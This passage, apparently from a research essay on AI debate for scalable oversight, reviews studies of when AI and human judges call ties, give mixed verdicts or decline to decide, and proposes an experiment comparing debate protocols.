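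Some of the theory does concern accuracy, and it is less favourable to forced choices. Samuelson (1991) modelled final-offer arbitration between parties who each have private information about what a case is worth, and found that outcomes reflect the merits of the case only crudely. Fluet and Gabuthy (2014), in *Conventional versus Final-Offer Arbitration*, compared the two procedures when informed parties can spend money on misrepresenting their case. The parties spend less on this under final-offer arbitration, but the arbitrator makes larger errors, so conventional arbitration is better if accuracy is valuable enough.

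That suggests letting the judge in an AI debate name her own figure. But the arbitrator in Fluet and Gabuthy's model knows that both sides have a reason to exaggerate and rationally corrects for it. A weaker judge facing two AI debaters may not know how much to correct. If she doesn't, letting her choose any figure gives the debaters more ways to influence her choice.

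## Whether judges give an in-between verdict when they may

Letting judges name their own figure, or accept a claim between the two sides, helps only if they do so. Researchers have tested this mostly on AI judges, by allowing them to call a tie, report mixed evidence or decline to decide. The judges often took a side anyway. In other experiments, they called ties between answers that were clearly unequal.

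### Neutral when answering, one-sided when judging

Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, tested five language models on about 900 questions that divide people. The questions came from ten datasets and covered moral dilemmas, matters of taste, social customs, political controversies and unsolved scientific problems. They include whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music and whether there are parallel universes. Where a dataset recorded people's answers, the researchers generally kept questions on which at most 70 per cent of people agreed.

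Each question had two sides, and each model dealt with it in four ways:

- It answered the question itself, with a neutral answer such as "debatable" among the options.
- It read a short argument for each side and marked each one separately out of ten. Equal marks counted as neutral.
- It compared the two arguments and picked the better one or called a tie.
- It judged a three-round debate between two copies of itself, again with a tie allowed.

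Models may favour an argument because of where it appears, so the judge saw every debate in both orders, and the researchers reversed the order in half of the comparisons. The table shows how often each model was neutral, averaged over the ten datasets.

| Model | Answering | Marking separately | Comparing | Judging a debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 61% | 61% | 6% | 8% |
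| GPT-4o | 72% | 33% | 11% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61% | 38% | under 1% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69% | 29% | under 1% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 88% | 33% | 13% | 38% |

In 46 of the 50 pairings of five models with ten datasets, the model was less neutral when judging a debate than when answering the question. The four exceptions all involved Llama models. On a dataset that asks which of two events better explains how a very short story ends, the smaller Llama's share of neutral verdicts rose from 10 per cent when answering to 59 per cent after a debate, and the larger one's rose from 8 to 23 per cent.

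Radharapu and colleagues conclude that debate doesn't preserve neutrality. But comparing the last two columns, which both describe judges, would also help in choosing a debate protocol. In 45 of the 50 pairings, the model called more ties after a debate than after comparing two short arguments. The difference may be due to the instructions. The debate judge could call a tie if both options were "equally correct or incorrect", while the comparing judge had to say which response was better, considering qualities such as depth and creativity.

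More recent models still hedge when they write. In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) compared essays by people and by five leading models on questions from *New York Times* debates. On questions with two clear sides, 76 per cent of the human essays took a strong stance, compared with 63 per cent of the models'. Asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models typically argued for keeping basic hygiene but giving up the pursuit of sterility, while only two of the nine human writers did. Debaters that choose their own answers may therefore start with moderate ones, and whether they keep them will depend on the judge.

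### What a tie can mean

A judge can think a question is debatable and still find one essay better than the other, so some of the drop between answering and comparing may come from the change of task. A further test by Radharapu and colleagues supports this. They replaced each argument with a bare answer, such as "Yes" or "No", and had GPT-4o compare them. Its ties rose from 22 to 99 per cent on matters of taste, and from 2 to 84 per cent on unsolved scientific problems. GPT-4o described such short answers as unhelpful, so it was calling a tie between two bad responses, which is different from judging that the truth lies between them.

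GPT-4o also gave far fewer neutral answers when the researchers didn't list neutrality as an option. Across nine of the datasets, the average share of neutral answers fell from 71 to 38 per cent. It fell only from 97 to 89 per cent on matters of taste, but from 85 to 31 per cent on questions where websites disagree. A developer who wants in-between verdicts should probably tell the judge that such verdicts are allowed.

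The researchers then had each model judge debates between other models. Each judge declared a tie in much the same share of debates whichever models were debating, which suggests that a developer can affect verdicts more by changing the judge than by changing the debaters. The judges may still have responded to the arguments, because two sets of debates can produce the same number of ties on different questions.

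These results give little evidence about whether a judge would recognise a correct answer in the middle. If the judge calls a tie between 20 and 80, nobody learns that the factory's inspection test catches 50 defects. Disagreement among people also doesn't show that the truth lies between their views. For example, parallel universes either exist or they don't, even if people are evenly divided on the question. Radharapu and colleagues accept that a neutral answer isn't always the right response to a disputed question. Their models also date from 2024 or earlier.

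### Newer judges with mixed evidence

Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, used newer models and chose claims for which a mixed verdict could be correct. The claims came from AVeriTeC, a collection for which people gathered evidence for and against each claim and then labelled the claim "supported", "refuted", "conflicting evidence" or "not enough evidence".

One claim is that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refutes this for healthy people, with a qualification for patients with lung disease who wear N95 masks for long periods. The correct label is therefore "conflicting", which here means that the answer is conditional. A panel of three older models had all this evidence and could choose "conflicting", but it called the claim refuted, with an average confidence of 96 per cent.

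Xu gave 150 claims with the "conflicting" label to four models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. The models took a side on 21 to 48 per cent of the claims, even though the instructions encouraged a "conflicting" verdict with a list of situations that called for it and three worked examples. When the instructions only named the four verdicts, the models took a side on 59 to 64 per cent. Mistral Small 4 took a side least often under the detailed instructions, but it was also the least accurate on claims where one side was right, so a low rate doesn't necessarily show good judgement.

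In a fresh conversation, Xu asked the judges only whether the evidence was materially two-sided. Two of them gave answers reliable enough to use. They answered yes for about two-thirds of the mixed claims on which they had earlier taken a side, but for fewer than 12 per cent of the claims on which they had rightly taken one. So these judges often gave a one-sided verdict even when they could identify the evidence as mixed. A developer could ask this question separately and review any one-sided verdict that conflicts with the answer. Having the judge break the claim into parts before giving a verdict worked less well. It corrected only about half of the mistakes and led the strongest judge to call some one-sided evidence conflicting.

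Xu relied on the dataset's labels without independently checking them, and kept the models' reasoning off or at a minimum where possible, though more reasoning might help. The judges also read the evidence directly, without debaters trying to persuade them.

### Judges that should decline to decide

When both sides of a debate are wrong, the judge should reject both answers. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, tested a legal version of this problem. The models had to pick the correct holding, a court's ruling on a point of law, from a list. In 1,670 of 5,314 questions, Demir had replaced the correct holding with a wrong one, so the right response was "none of them". Six generative language models still picked a holding in 38 to 86 per cent of those questions. Demir also tested a second type of model, which gives each option a probability instead of writing text. Accepting a language model's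 answer only when the second model agreed halved the number of wrong citations.

Judges also tend to decide when they lack the necessary facts. *Learning When Not to Decide* (2026) describes four AI systems that ruled on whether people met legal eligibility rules. In cases with a crucial fact missing, they were right only 15 per cent of the time, because they usually said yes or no when they should have deferred. Explicit instructions to withhold a decision made them so cautious that they failed to decide clear cases. A method that takes the system through a checklist of the evidence it needs did better, reaching 89 per cent accuracy overall.

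### Ties that hide a real difference

In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), AI judges compared pairs of passages that differed in relevance to a search query. They called a tie in roughly 24 to 45 per cent of cases, and did so more often when the difference was smaller. When they chose a passage, they were right more than 85 per cent of the time, so forcing them to choose might have recovered some of the differences they missed.

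Whether a judge declares a tie can depend more on how the developer asks for the verdict than on the judge's opinion. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 marked responses separately from 0 to 100 and often gave two of them the same mark. The researchers took 3,662 such pairs in which one response was better according to their reference standard. When they asked GPT-5 to compare the two directly, with a tie allowed, it chose one in 97.9 per cent of the pairs and was right 78.5 per cent of the time. Radharapu and colleagues' models also produced far more ties when marking responses separately than when comparing them. A tie between separate marks may therefore mean only that the marks were too coarse to show a difference.

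People also call ties. On Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers, the median tie rate for a pair of models is 11.4 per cent, according to *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026). The rate rises to 21.1 per cent when the two models are closely matched, as it should if people call ties for good reasons.

A judge can also give an in-between verdict by grading on a scale. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) includes a test in which an AI model rated how misleading claims were, from 0 to 1. The researchers compared its ratings with verdicts from the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact.

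| PolitiFact's verdict | Model's average rating |
| --- | --- |
| True | 0.37 |
| Mostly true | 0.55 |
| Mostly false | 0.77 |
| False | 0.90 |

The ratings put the four groups in the right order. But when the researchers converted them to true or false, the model identified 92 per cent of the false and mostly false claims and only 52 per cent of the true and mostly true ones. The conversion lost some of the information in the ratings. The ratings were also too harsh on true claims, which should score close to 0, so a developer would have to correct for that before using them as rewards. The choice of scale also matters, as *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that AI judges agreed best with people on a scale from 0 to 5.

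### People and AI models as judges

A developer might prefer human judges if AI judges have these faults. Carro and colleagues compared human and AI judges on ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as mirror life. For each of 100 narrower questions, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated a true statement and a false one over three rounds. Judges chose a statement and rated their confidence from 0 to 100, both before and after the debate. Each of the 507 people in the study saw only one debate or consultancy, and about half of them started with a false general belief about the topic.

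The table gives the percentage of correct choices. In the weighted vote, people judged separately and the more confident ones counted for more.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One person | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| People, weighted vote | 45.8 | 65.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 | 90.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.8 |
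| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 78.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3 | 47.5 |

Debate helped people, but consultancy with a single adviser didn't, as their accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. Among the AI judges in the table, only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant.

Most of the AI judges were still right far more often than people. Carro and colleagues think this is because the facts were probably in the models' training data. That advantage would disappear on questions whose answers the judge doesn't know, which are the questions scalable oversight is meant for. How much judges improve during the debate is therefore a better guide than their final score, and people improved more. But a single person who is right 57.6 per cent of the time is a poor source of training signals, so a developer who uses human judges should combine the verdicts of several.

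Combining judges worked best when they voted independently. Discussing the debate afterwards didn't help people, who were right 63.0 per cent of the time before the discussion and 62.2 per cent after it. Panels of copies of one AI model fell from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent correct when they had to reach a consensus. In three-judge panels of copies that didn't have to agree, a judge outnumbered by the other two gave up a right answer 26 per cent of the time and a wrong one 18 per cent. Experts similarly talked each other out of right answers in disagreement resolution. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern, so mixing models may help.

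One statement in each pair was meant to be true, and nobody could declare a tie. The study therefore supports using several independent people to judge a choice between two answers, but it doesn't show how they would treat an answer in the middle. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves, and no subject experts checked them.

### The missing experiment

An experiment could compare the protocols directly if it combined the in-between verdict that Radharapu and colleagues allowed with the known right answers that Carro and colleagues used. Neither study had both. The design below is a proposal that none of these researchers has carried out.

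The questions could use records like the factory's, with a number that the debaters can work out but the judge can't. Suppose the two opposed answers are 20 and 80. On half of the questions, the true figure is 20 or 80. On the other half, it is 35, 50 or 65, equally often. The judge doesn't know which kind of question she has. The records should be new, because a model can sometimes answer correctly from memory without enough evidence, a problem that *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) raises about similar tests.

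Each protocol would then run on the same questions, with the same limit on how much the judge reads:

1. Assigned answers, where the judge must pick 20 or 80.
2. Assigned answers, where the judge names her own figure.
3. Free answers, where the judge picks one.
4. Single claims, where Alice proposes a range of fixed width and tries again if the judge rejects it.
5. Disagreement resolution, with the experts free to agree on any number.
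6. No debate, where the judge sees only a random sample of the records.

The measure is the distance between the final figure and the truth, averaged separately for the two kinds of question. In single-claim debates, the final figure would be the middle of the accepted range. The next table uses four imaginary judges to show why the averages should stay separate.

| Judge | Average error when the truth is 20 or 80 | Average error when the truth is 35, 50 or 65 |
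| --- | --- | --- |
| Knows the truth but must pick 20 or 80 | 0 | 20 |
| Knows the truth but moves halfway towards 50 | 15 | 5 |
| Always says 50 | 30 | 10 |
| Knows the truth and names it | 0 | 0 |

If the two kinds of question are equally common, the first two judges have the same overall error of 10. The forced choice has a lower error than the judge who leans towards the middle if most answers are at one end, and a higher error if most are in between. Even the judge who always says 50 beats the forced choice if more than three-quarters of the answers are in between. A single average could therefore make almost any protocol look best, depending on the mix of questions. With 200 questions of each kind, and errors with a standard deviation of 20, the average for each kind would have a margin of error of about 3.

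Ties need separate counts too. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) treats a tie as correct when two answers are equally good, but as lost information when one is moderately better. If the answers are 20 and 80, a tie is correct when the truth is 50, but when the truth is 65, a tie loses the information that 80 is closer. The judge should also state her doubt separately, because equal credence in both answers could mean either that she is unsure or that she thinks the truth lies between them.

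For answers that aren't numbers, the experiment could use recent fact-checks. PolitiFact's scale includes "half true" for a claim that is partly accurate but leaves out important details or takes things out of context (*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, 2025). The distance would be the number of steps between the judge's verdict and PolitiFact's. For a conditional answer, the distance could be the share of cases that the answer gets wrong. For example, if a medicine is safe only for adults, "the medicine is safe" would be wrong for the children in the test set.

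Results so far vary so much from one judge to another that experiments should use several AI models as judges, along with groups of people who judge independently. If the people in a group each give a number, the experimenter could take the median.

A second stage would train the debaters on each protocol's verdicts and then ask them new questions of both kinds, without a debate. If a trained model's answer is 50 when the truth is 80, the judge has been rewarding moderation, while an answer of 80 when the truth is 50 means the judge has been rewarding overstatement.
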